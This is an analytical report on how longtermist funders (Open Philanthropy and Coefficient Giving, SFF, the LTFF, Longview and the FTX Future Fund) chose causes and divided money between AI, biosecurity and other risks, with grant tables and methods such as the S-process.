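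The table also puts a rough limit on how much money Open Philanthropy could have moved from other causes to AI. Yearly funding for AI and field-building rose by $285 million, from $66 million in 2017–2019 to $351 million in 2025. Biosecurity funding also rose, from $41 million to $65 million. The remaining causes received only $13 million a year in 2017–2019, so moving all of it to AI would account for less than 5% of the increase in AI and field-building. Adjusting for inflation changes this result little.

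The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Biosecurity received $11 million less than in 2017–2019, while AI and field-building received $102 million more. If all other causes had fallen to zero, their losses and biosecurity's together would equal about a quarter of AI's gain. Adjusting for inflation of more than a fifth over the period raises that limit to about two-fifths. This is a worst case, because the earlier figures include other donors and biosecurity grants can be unusually low in a single year. Still, some displacement before 2025 is possible.

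A larger budget explains most of the growth in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion that year, over 50% more than in 2024, which implies an increase of about $330 million across all causes. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied roughly $100 million of the increase, leaving about $230 million from Good Ventures. Funding for AI, field-building and biosecurity together grew by $218 million.

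These figures are rounded, and some of the AI and biosecurity money may have come from other donors. But they suggest that Good Ventures could pay for the growth in AI funding without cutting its other giving, and that nearly all of its extra money went to AI and biosecurity. A small longtermist cause could therefore have kept its existing grants but received almost none of the decade's largest increase in funding.

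## How did Open Philanthropy first choose its longtermist causes?

Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity and AI between 2014 and 2016, when it had few staff and had made few longtermist grants. Its staff compared possible catastrophes, picked those that seemed most dangerous and least funded, and looked for people to run the programmes. They only afterwards worked out how much longtermist causes should get in total.

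### Three tests for a cause

Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* lists three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially large philanthropists. Early reports used the opposite term, "crowdedness". Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to help make progress. A cause did not need to do well on all three.

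Staff applied these tests in stages. In a shallow investigation, they spoke to a few experts and read enough to learn how serious a problem was, what anyone could do about it and who was already working on it. If the cause still looked promising, they had many more conversations, reviewed the academic literature and sometimes made small grants to learn what there was to fund. They then judged whether they could find enough good grants to make in the cause to justify looking for a programme officer.

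### Comparing catastrophes

By mid-2014 staff had published shallow investigations of seven specific risks and looked more closely at solar geoengineering. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, judged that catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and neglectedness. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account. The risks did less well on tractability, because humanity has little practice with such events and a funder would find it hard to tell whether it had made a difference.

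Berger worried more about human-made risks than natural ones. If our species had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than that. Technologies that are only decades old have no similar track record. A known weakness of the argument is that nobody would be around to observe a history in which humans had died out.

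His findings on six of the risks were roughly these:

| Risk | Importance | Who else was paying | What a funder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Pandemics now, engineered pathogens later | US government, about $5 billion in 2012; very little from foundations | Improve weak preparedness, though the best grants were unclear |
| Solar geoengineering | Possible emergency response to climate change, and possible cause of conflict | About $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments | Fund research and work on governance |
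| AI | Potentially extreme, but very hard to forecast | Very little philanthropy | Pay for a public assessment by credible researchers |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme | Philanthropists, tens of millions of dollars a year | Look for gaps in existing funding |
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe this century | NASA and a private foundation | Help track the remaining objects |
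| Volcanic eruptions | Under a 1% chance of major crop failures this century | Little or no philanthropy | Very little, since nobody can prevent an eruption |

Berger ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third, with low confidence. He was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not expect powerful autonomous systems to become a serious danger soon, and he guessed that AI would get less money than the other two. In a note added to the same post, Karnofsky said he found AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it was unlikely to help. The three tests could not settle this disagreement because they had no rule for weighing importance against tractability.

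### From a shortlist to two causes

In early 2015, two Open Philanthropy staff members attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI. Open Philanthropy said this changed its views substantially, because an open letter that followed showed that many experts thought useful preparatory research was possible. Elon Musk's $10 million gift then made it harder to tell how neglected the field still was. Staff ranked biosecurity first and put AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms in a second group.

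Open Philanthropy thought biological risks were more threatening than anything else on its list, with the possible exception of AI. It also thought biosecurity suited a full-time specialist better than the other leading causes did. A funder could work with local, national or international bodies, and had to balance protection from natural outbreaks in the near term with protection from engineered ones later.

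In 2014 Open Philanthropy planned to pick a few causes and commit $5 million to $30 million a year to them. The 2015 plan kept a longer list of causes and aimed to be close to one "big bet" within six months, either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. The timing of grants therefore depended partly on which opportunities turned up. The three longtermist grants of 2015, all too small to count as big bets, went to Berger's three leading causes, one each. The largest went to AI, which he had ranked third.

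As of March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed only biosecurity and AI as focus areas. Staff were already unsure whether to hire a geoengineering specialist, because so few people worked on the subject that the specialist might have had to persuade researchers to enter it.

### Hits-based giving and the programme officer

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) said that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, so Open Philanthropy would value a grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. "Hits" are the rare successes that make up for many failures. The AI grants fit this approach, as Karnofsky thought they would more likely than not have no impact.

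Karnofsky also thought that large groups tend to agree on defensible grants and seldom on exceptional ones. He wanted the best-informed person on each cause to set most of its strategy and choose most of its grants, although he and Tuna still had to approve them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that officers who must justify everything to less informed superiors can end up recommending grants that are easy to defend instead of those they think are best.

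Officers had so much freedom that hiring them was a very important decision. In *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer*, GiveWell described appointing Chloe Cockburn to recommend at least $5 million a year for criminal justice reform. GiveWell considered her hiring higher-stakes than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made. The biosecurity post was similar, since Open Philanthropy's *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* advertised for a recognised expert to lead the whole programme.

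Open Philanthropy was willing to stay out of a cause that passed all three tests if it couldn't find the right person. Once it had appointed an officer, it preferred to keep the budget fairly stable from year to year, so one appointment could lead to many years of grants. AI was an exception, because staff thought generalists could handle it at first, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant on that basis.

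The danger of relying on a few trusted people is that they may all share the same mistakes. Berger had found that most people who compared catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky belonged to that community and shared a house with friends from it. He accepted some risk of an echo chamber because excluding friends would have meant losing some of the advice he valued most. To limit that risk, staff had to disclose relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. Staff may catch a biased grant this way, but they are less likely to notice an assumption that everyone involved shares.

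### Dividing money among worldviews

The three tests work reasonably well for comparing volcanoes with pandemics, but less well for comparing pandemics with malaria or caged hens, because people disagree about whose welfare counts and how far to trust guesses about the distant future. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

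His main example compared malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. Nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if hens and humans count equally, 100 times as much if a human counts 100 times as much as a hen, and none if hens do not count at all. Almost any fixed weight for hens would therefore direct all the money to either the nets or the campaigns.

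Counting the long-run future makes the problem worse. By 2018 Karnofsky thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. If all causes are compared on a single scale, that chance multiplies the expected value of preventing extinction by at least 100 billion, which would outweigh almost anything else a donor could fund.

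One reason to divide the money anyway is that each cause has diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, giving a cause like AI risk ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. If a fixed sum does five units of good under the best of ten worldviews and one unit under each of the other nine, spreading ten such sums evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all ten into the best does 5 × 2 = 10.

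But on the same assumptions, concentrating the money on the best worldview does more good if it is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for dividing the money fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and many longtermists believe that one is. He thought, though, that the plausible worldviews were of roughly similar value once he allowed for doubts about the whole method of estimating that value.

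Karnofsky's other main argument does not need a common scale. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might decide that anyone with vastly more money than the rest would fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person's own cause would lose at most about half of what it could have achieved, while the others would gain far more. He also saw practical benefits, such as having experienced staff ready if Open Philanthropy changed its mind.

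### The 2018 update

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the available money into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. The long-termist worldview judged a grant by how much it improved the odds of a good long-run future. The two near-termist worldviews looked at benefits over a shorter period, such as the next 50 years, and differed on whether animals counted. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend:

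- at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist work;
- about 10% for "straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations;
- at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, some of which could also serve long-termist aims;
- a substantial but unspecified amount for farm animals.

Under this plan, Open Philanthropy would first set a total for longtermist causes and then divide it among them. A biosecurity grant had to be better than other longtermist uses of the money, such as AI research, but it did not have to be better than buying malaria nets. Unless the total grew, more money for AI would mean less for other longtermist causes.

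In practice, the choice of causes and the size of the longtermist budget were not fully separate decisions. Open Philanthropy had chosen biosecurity and AI two years earlier, and Karnofsky's view of AI was one of his reasons for making the budget for all longtermist causes so large. He thought that if AI might soon transform the world, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future.

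The 50% applied to all the money the donors would eventually give, so the share in any one year could differ. That may partly explain why 80,000 Hours estimated that only 29% of effective altruist giving in 2019 went to longtermist causes and field-building, although this estimate also covers other donors.

### Giving now or later

Each bucket also needed a rule for when to spend. In 2016 staff had roughly compared grants in every cause with giving cash to poor people. Under the 2018 plan, they would compare each grant with the "last dollar" in its own bucket, meaning the least valuable dollar that the bucket would otherwise spend, now or later. Suppose the last million dollars in the long-termist bucket would reduce risk by one unit. Staff should then make a grant that offers two units per million, but save the money if a grant offers only half a unit. Investment returns strengthen the case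 for waiting, because they let the bucket buy more later.

Karnofsky turned the plan into a yearly figure only for straightforward charity. He set aside 5% of each year's giving, plus a flexible pot worth 5% of all available capital. GiveWell could spend the pot over anywhere from five to more than 50 years, and chose a pace near the fast end because it thought the advantages of giving early outweighed the expected investment returns. After some adjustments, this gave $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* used the same method to reach $64 million for 2018.

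Karnofsky had not settled whether to treat worldviews as beliefs with probabilities or as rival parties that could bargain. Such parties might agree in advance to increase the long-termist bucket if catastrophic risk turned out to be higher than expected, but he had no firm method for working out these deals. He also expected that giving could take ten years or more to peak. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* said that staff still wanted clearer thinking on worldviews before they raised annual giving much further.

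### Judgment or calculation?

The main objection is that the 50% did not come from a calculation. Karnofsky called the weighing of worldviews a "major and subjective judgment call". He relied even more openly on intuition for the 10% for straightforward charity. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little to him and more than 50% clearly too much, and he admitted he could not explain in a satisfying way why the money mattered.

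Open Philanthropy answered that a calculation would only hide the judgment. The result would depend on whether value was measured in human lives or chicken lives, and neither unit is neutral. Suppose a donor gives equal odds to two views, one on which a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and one on which it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to helping chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and all the money goes to helping humans.

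Expected-value calculations are also not a fair answer to someone who distrusts speculation about the far future, because speculative numbers dominate them. *The Train to Crazy Town*, a later forum essay, defends dividing resources among worldviews in rough proportion to their credibility. It argues that maximising on one scale, though it may suit ideal agents, is too risky for everyone else.

Open Philanthropy proposed making the judgment easier to challenge. Staff might each enter their own values in a spreadsheet, discuss the differences and report the medians. Good Ventures' funders would then decide.

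This is a good reason to distrust any single formula, but a much weaker reason to choose 50%. Karnofsky argued that longtermist work was neglected, potentially enormously valuable and unusually timely. These points support a large share, but they don't rule out 30% or 70%. For a funder giving $400 million a year, a difference of ten percentage points is $40 million a year.

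## How did the smaller funds divide their money?

Open Philanthropy planned to set a total for longtermist causes first and choose grants afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) starts with applications instead. Its evaluators judge what each applicant could do with more money, and their combined choices determine the split among causes. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also began with applications, while Longview Philanthropy designs a strategy for each wealthy donor it advises. SFF, LTFF and Longview all gave most of their money to AI.

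### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because evaluators and donors use it to simulate many ways of sharing out the decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes roughly these steps:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good every further dollar would do for each applicant. The value normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
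2. The donor makes similar estimates for the evaluators, which determine how much money each one directs.
3. An algorithm takes the evaluators in turn. On each turn it gives a small sum to the applicant that one evaluator values most at that point, after counting what the applicant has already received.
4. The evaluators vote on what to discuss, argue about it and revise their estimates, and the algorithm runs again.
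5. The donor makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

An invented example shows how this differs from taking an average. Ana and Ben each direct $200,000, in steps of $100,000. The table shows how many points each gives to an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 10, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Vaccine group | 5, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
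| Food-supply group | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 2 |

Ana goes first and picks the AI group (10 points). Ben picks the food group (8). Ana picks the AI group again because its second $100,000 is still worth 8 points to her. Ben then picks the vaccine group (6). The AI group ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each.

If the algorithm used average scores, the AI group would get $300,000 and the vaccine group $100,000. The food group would get nothing, because Ana's zero lowers its average to 4 points. If the donor instead trusted Ana more and let her direct $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the AI group would get $300,000, the food group would keep its $100,000, and the vaccine group would get nothing, even though both evaluators quite like it.

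SFF aims to favour applicants that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025, for example, it recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction. One panel of three evaluators recommended all but $46,000 of that. SFF also used a simulated evaluator that year, built from the average of everyone's estimates, to direct only about a tenth of the money.

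Applicants usually need a quick grant from a "speculator" before the evaluators consider them. According to Manifund, about 40 speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, and winning one guarantees a place in the next round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one. A cause that interests none of the speculators therefore has little chance, even if the evaluators are open to it.

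### How much SFF gave

Totals at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew quickly in 2021 and again in 2023. The first column of figures below adds up the rounds in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The second column gives the totals from SFF's homepage.

| Year | Announced rounds | Homepage total |
|---|---|---|
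| 2019 | $2.0M | – |
| 2020 | $5.4M | – |
| 2021 | $19.4M | – |
| 2022 | $18.1M | – |
| 2023 | $42.3M, including $9.6M from Lightspeed Grants | $33M |
| 2024 | $24.0M | $41M |
| 2025 | $34.9M | $35M |

The homepage total for 2023 seems to leave out Lightspeed Grants, a separate scheme whose largest donor was also Jaan Tallinn. Including it raises the 2023 total from $33 million to $42 million, so the later total of $41 million is a small fall rather than a rise.

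The rounds SFF announced for 2024 add up to $17 million less than the total on its homepage. They include a special $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are safeguards built into computer hardware. SFF also set up an Initiative Committee that year to make grants without waiting for applications, and the committee's grants may explain part of the gap.

The 2025 total may overstate what grantees receive. About $9.7 million of the recommended money, or 28%, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. SFF hoped the pledges would make its grantees less dependent on a single funder. Applicants who accepted them also did better in the evaluation, because the algorithm counted the good that the outside money would do.

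### How SFF divided the 2025 round

AI received about 86% of SFF's money in 2025, according to the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The post assigns one or two causes to each of 89 recommended organisations, based on their websites. Its minimum for each cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on that cause. Its maximum adds the full grant of every other organisation that does some work on it, and its best estimate is the midpoint.

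| Cause | Best estimate | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4M | $28.2M–$30.6M | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6M | $2.3M–$2.9M | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2M | $0.03M–$0.3M | Under 1% |
| Everything else | $2.1M | $1.3M–$2.9M | 6% |

SFF's own list supports the biosecurity minimum, which consists of two grants: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for the research group SecureBio. "Everything else" includes fertility, longevity and mathematics. For example, SFF recommended $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio, and marked the grant with two asterisks to show that two evaluators wanted to publicly disown it.

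The post's author had the impression that SFF's earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk, resilience and research on how to choose causes, but had not analysed them in the same depth. The author also noticed that many earlier grantees had moved into AI, so SFF's AI share could rise even if it kept funding the same organisations.

The grant lists partly support this impression. In 2024 SFF recommended $590,000 for three groups that work on catastrophic risks in general: Global Shield, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Only ALLFED appears on the 2025 list, with $30,000, though the other two may not have applied.

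Biosecurity did not decline in the same way. The S-process recommended a combined $1.35 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA in the second half of 2023, $0.38 million in 2024 and $2.25 million in 2025. Biosecurity, including a third, smaller group, accounted for 16% of the $9.16 million recommended in the second half of 2023. Its share has since halved, mainly because the AI grants grew so much.

More money would have changed the split only at first. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff simulated how the same evaluators would have spent an extra $5 million or $15 million. SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million, more than any other recipient and about 16% of the money listed. It would have received only $170,000 of the next $10 million. The evaluators apparently thought SecureBio could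 use a little more money very well but not a lot more, and the list contains few other biosecurity opportunities.

### Different values, same cause

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to bring in people with different outlooks. According to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), it created two extra panels in 2024, for values it calls fairness and freedom. Each has its own evaluators, who work alongside those on the main panel.

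SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness panels to recommend $2 million to $4 million each in 2025. Instead, the three Freedom evaluators directed $14.0 million, nearly eight times as much as the three Fairness evaluators, who directed $1.8 million. The six evaluators on the main panel directed $15.0 million.

The new panels made little difference to which causes received money. The two largest Freedom recommendations went to MIRI and to PIBBSS, another AI safety research group, and the largest Fairness recommendation went to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The main panel accounted for 97% of the money for SecureBio and SecureDNA. People who disagreed about values may still have agreed that AI was the most important problem, or they may have had more AI projects to choose from.

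### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF relied on part-time managers whose main work was research, policy or running organisations. The idea was that they would recognise promising newcomers in their own fields. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, many of them to individuals. Its grants averaged about $43,000 over the fund's lifetime, while SFF's recommendations averaged $390,000 in 2025.

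The fund's public records then show a sharp drop, to 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025. The records are incomplete, but the drop is probably real, because Manifund compared them with EA Funds' payout chart and mentioned no gap for 2025. It did mention one for 2026, when the chart showed $1.52 million and the records showed $0.69 million.

The LTFF could support any longtermist cause, and few other funders were making AI safety grants when it opened in 2017. According to its managers, it had become mostly an AI fund in its last few years. The change is hard to date precisely because the managers stopped explaining their choices publicly. Their last narrative report covers May 2023 to March 2024.

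The LTFF's donors may have influenced the change. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant of $3.1 million and another $760,000, most or all of it from Tallinn through SFF and Lightspeed, equal about 70% of what the fund gave away in a typical year. Its managers could choose other causes, but much of the money for their work came from two donors who cared a great deal about AI.

The managers closed the fund in August 2026 because they wanted to spend their time on other things. Some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, had also caused legal and reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. They did not hand the fund to a new team because they thought donors had trusted them personally and successors should earn their own reputation.

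EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money. The new fund makes the same kind of small, early grants. Unlike the LTFF, it will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only if they also involve AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those fields and know less about them.

### Longview's donors

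Longview Philanthropy looks for clients who can give at least $1 million a year. About 80% of the money it directed in 2025 went to AI safety. A staff member said this was more than double the amount it directed to AI safety in 2024.

Longview's pooled Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. Longview also has funds for nuclear weapons policy and digital minds, which help explain why it gave a larger share of its money than SFF did to causes other than AI.

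In 2026 Longview decided to close its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had supported work on several catastrophic risks and accepted donations from the general public. Longview's private funds are open only to people who give more than $100,000. With the LTFF gone as well, someone with $500 to give had fewer ways to support a mixture of longtermist causes and let experts divide the money among them.

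### The grantmakers of 2023

Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's second round of 2023, with a similar pool of applicants but different evaluators. Lightspeed decided first, and SFF's evaluators then took its grants into account so that nobody received too much. Lightspeed's recommendations totaled $9.62 million and ranged from $1,000 to $493,000.

Lightspeed used some small grants to support unusual ideas. It recommended $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition, $30,000 for a study of war strategy and $16,800 for a project on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific results do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. These three grants made up about 1% of its total, and most of the rest went to AI.

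Manifund gives its regrantors, mostly people with experience in the field, budgets they can spend without asking a committee. Applicants post their proposals in public and can get money within days. Manifund moved about $6 million to AI safety in 2025 through 144 grants, but this includes grants that other funders made through the site, such as $1.75 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

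### Did the smaller funds widen the range of causes?

SFF was even more concentrated on AI than Coefficient Giving was. Of the money SFF gave to AI and biosecurity in 2025, 92% went to AI. Coefficient Giving's equivalent share was about 86% if its GCR Opportunities Fund spent everything on AI, and lower otherwise.

The smaller funds paid for a wider range of work within AI. Good Ventures had declined to support some conservative groups that worked on AI policy, whereas SFF recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Lightspeed recommended about $139,000 in 2023 for three projects that campaigned for a pause or moratorium on AI development. An AI group that the largest funder had turned down could therefore try other funders, while an organisation working on food supplies after a catastrophe was much less likely to find a replacement.

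Of the smaller funds, Longview probably gave the most to causes outside AI safety, roughly $15 million in 2025. SFF gave them less than $5 million. Macroscopic Ventures also supported some work on suffering risks. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave $65 million to biosecurity alone, so even the causes outside AI depended mostly on it.

Tallinn has his own list of priorities, which includes speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Two donors can independently conclude that AI is the most dangerous technology of the century, so agreement with Open Philanthropy doesn't show that the smaller funds simply copied it.

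But the funds were not very independent of one another. They shared donors and applicants, and drew their evaluators from a fairly small circle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, among the evaluators. Two of the fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI. They sat on the main panel, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Even so, people who have devoted their careers to AI risk are likely to find AI projects more convincing than most outsiders would.

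The money became less independent in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz funded 46% of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF also lists a second donor in late 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which gave a much smaller share, about $1.5 million to four groups, although Manifund describes the 2026 round as SFF's first with more than one donor. Moskovitz also joined Tallinn and the LTFF in funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a scheme based on the S-process, which expected to give away about $45 million.

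This arrangement still gives Moskovitz a second opinion, because SFF's evaluators can choose groups that Coefficient Giving's staff would reject. But applicants lose some protection if Moskovitz decides to stop funding AI safety. Before 2026, that decision would not have affected SFF's budget, whereas now it could cost SFF nearly half of its main round.

SFF made one deliberate attempt to fund causes other than AI in 2026. It announced separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million reserved for each. These causes do not have to compete with AI for that money, as they would in the ordinary S-process. But SFF reserved nothing for nuclear risk or resilience, the longtermist causes that had almost disappeared from its grants.

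## What did the FTX Future Fund support, and what changed when it collapsed?

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, and three of his colleagues also contributed large amounts. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with three others, including William MacAskill.

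*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) listed AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism among the fund's areas of interest. Beckstead told a reader that the fund's outlook was very similar to Open Philanthropy's. The fund's method was different, because it had no programme officers for particular causes. The team wanted to learn how many good projects each area contained before specialising.

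### How the fund found its grantees

The fund began with a three-week open call for applications. More than 1,700 people and groups applied, and the fund accepted 69, or 4%. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of these, or roughly 60 of the 69. It accepted less than 1% of the applications that scored lower.

The Future Fund team had hoped that technology founders from outside effective altruism would propose new organisations. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the applications the team liked came from people already in that community or working on the same problems. One reader of the update replied that three weeks was very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to devise a project. The team found the call for applications slow and distracting,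 and had no plans to repeat it soon.

The Future Fund was happier with its regranting programme, which gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. These regrantors could recommend grants to people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and usually replied within 72 hours. They were less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. By mid-June regrantors had used $31 million of it, and more than half had made no grants.

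Staff also chose 25 grants and investments themselves. These were worth $73 million, or 55% of the fund's total, even though the launch plan had emphasised letting other people find projects.

### Where the money went

The fund's update covers 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It gives a separate breakdown for each way of finding them, in millions of dollars:

| Area | Regrantors | Open call | Staff | Total |
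|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 7 | 3 | 24 | 34 |
| Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| AI | 11 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Epistemic institutions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Economic growth | 5 | Under 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Values and reflective processes | 1 | Under 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Great-power relations | Under 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Research to improve the fund's choices | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1 | 1 |
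| Space governance | Under 1 | Under 1 | 0 | Under 1 |
| Other | Under 1 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| **Total** | **31** | **27** | **73** | **132** |

The fund rounded its figures, so some rows and columns do not add up exactly. "Epistemic institutions" are organisations and tools that help people form accurate beliefs, such as forecasting platforms.

AI received 15% of the Future Fund's money overall, but regrantors favored it much more than staff did. Regrantors gave 35% of their money to AI and 3% to biosecurity, while staff gave 7% and 25%. Staff's biosecurity share was high partly because of a single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants. FTX collapsed before regrantors had spent all of their $100 million, and before it was clear which pattern would last. If regrantors had spent the rest in the same proportions, AI's share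 of the whole fund would have risen to about 22% and biosecurity's would have fallen to 16%.

A few large awards also shaped the smaller categories. The $15 million under "Other" in the staff column is almost certainly the grant to Longview Philanthropy, which was to pass the money on for global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work. Most of the fund's nuclear giving would therefore fall outside "Great-power relations".

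One reader of *Historical EA funding data* listed figures for the Future Fund's areas that match the fund's own table. The reader's total of $97 million is lower than the fund's because it excludes effective altruism grants, which the spreadsheet lists as a separate cause.

The fund made more awards after June. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund claimed to have awarded $160 million by 1 September. Sempere had taken the same figure as the total for the wider FTX Foundation, only part of which was longtermist. Fortune's version fits the update better, since $157 million is the sum of the $132 million already awarded and the $25 million the fund expected to award soon. If Fortune is right, nearly all of the $160 million was longtermist.

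Nobody has a complete list of these later awards. Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants...*, pointed to archived copies of the fund's grant pages from October and November 2022, but thought some grants were missing. Vipul Naik noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, was on the page on 31 August and gone by 9 September. The June breakdown is therefore the best evidence of how the fund divided its money, although it covers only the first half of the fund's existence.

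### A broader mix than Open Philanthropy's

In 2022, Open Philanthropy's three longtermist programmes covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. The Future Fund gave about $47 million, or 36% of its total, to areas outside these three.

That figure overstates the difference. Scholarships and talent searches for "exceptional people" resemble field-building, and 80,000 Hours had counted global priorities research as field-building too. Excluding the Longview grant and the money for exceptional people leaves about $22 million, or 17%. That money paid for work in areas where Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff had no programme, such as economic growth.

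The reader who added up the fund's areas also thought its mix was broader than Open Philanthropy's. The missing AI tags that distorted that reader's comparison of AI spending don't affect this comparison, because the mislabelled grants still belonged to one of the three programmes.

Another reader asked why a longtermist fund would support economic growth instead of work on specific existential risks. Beckstead replied that the fund was more confident about neglected risks such as AI and biosecurity, but thought growth was also good for the long-run future and wanted to see what people would propose. Funding the extra areas was therefore partly an experiment, and the team might have dropped some of them after a year or two.

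### What grantees received and kept

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Their letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A grantee with a published award of $1 million could therefore have received the full amount, a first instalment or nothing.

Building a Stronger Future, another foundation linked to Bankman-Fried, had promised the news organisation ProPublica a grant to be paid over several years. ProPublica still expected payments in April 2023 and April 2024, but Fortune reported that the foundation had put both on hold while it assessed its finances.

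Grantees could lose even money they had already received. In a bankruptcy, the people in charge of the failed company can sometimes reclaim recent payments to repay its creditors, which is called a clawback. Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 describes Future Fund grantees who had made decisions based on "funding promises that never materialized or were clawed back". Others had received their money but thought it wrong to spend it while FTX's customers were still owed theirs.

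The June total also includes investments, such as the $10 million for HelixNano and $1 million for the prediction platform Manifold Markets. The fund could have hoped to get some of this money back.

The amount that grantees eventually kept depends mostly on the largest awards. Of the 262 awards, 41 were worth $500,000 or more, and these made up $109 million, or 83% of the money. The 119 awards below $50,000 came to $2 million. Losing one of these would barely change the fund's total, but it could cost a student or researcher most of a year's income.

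### Open Philanthropy pauses its grants
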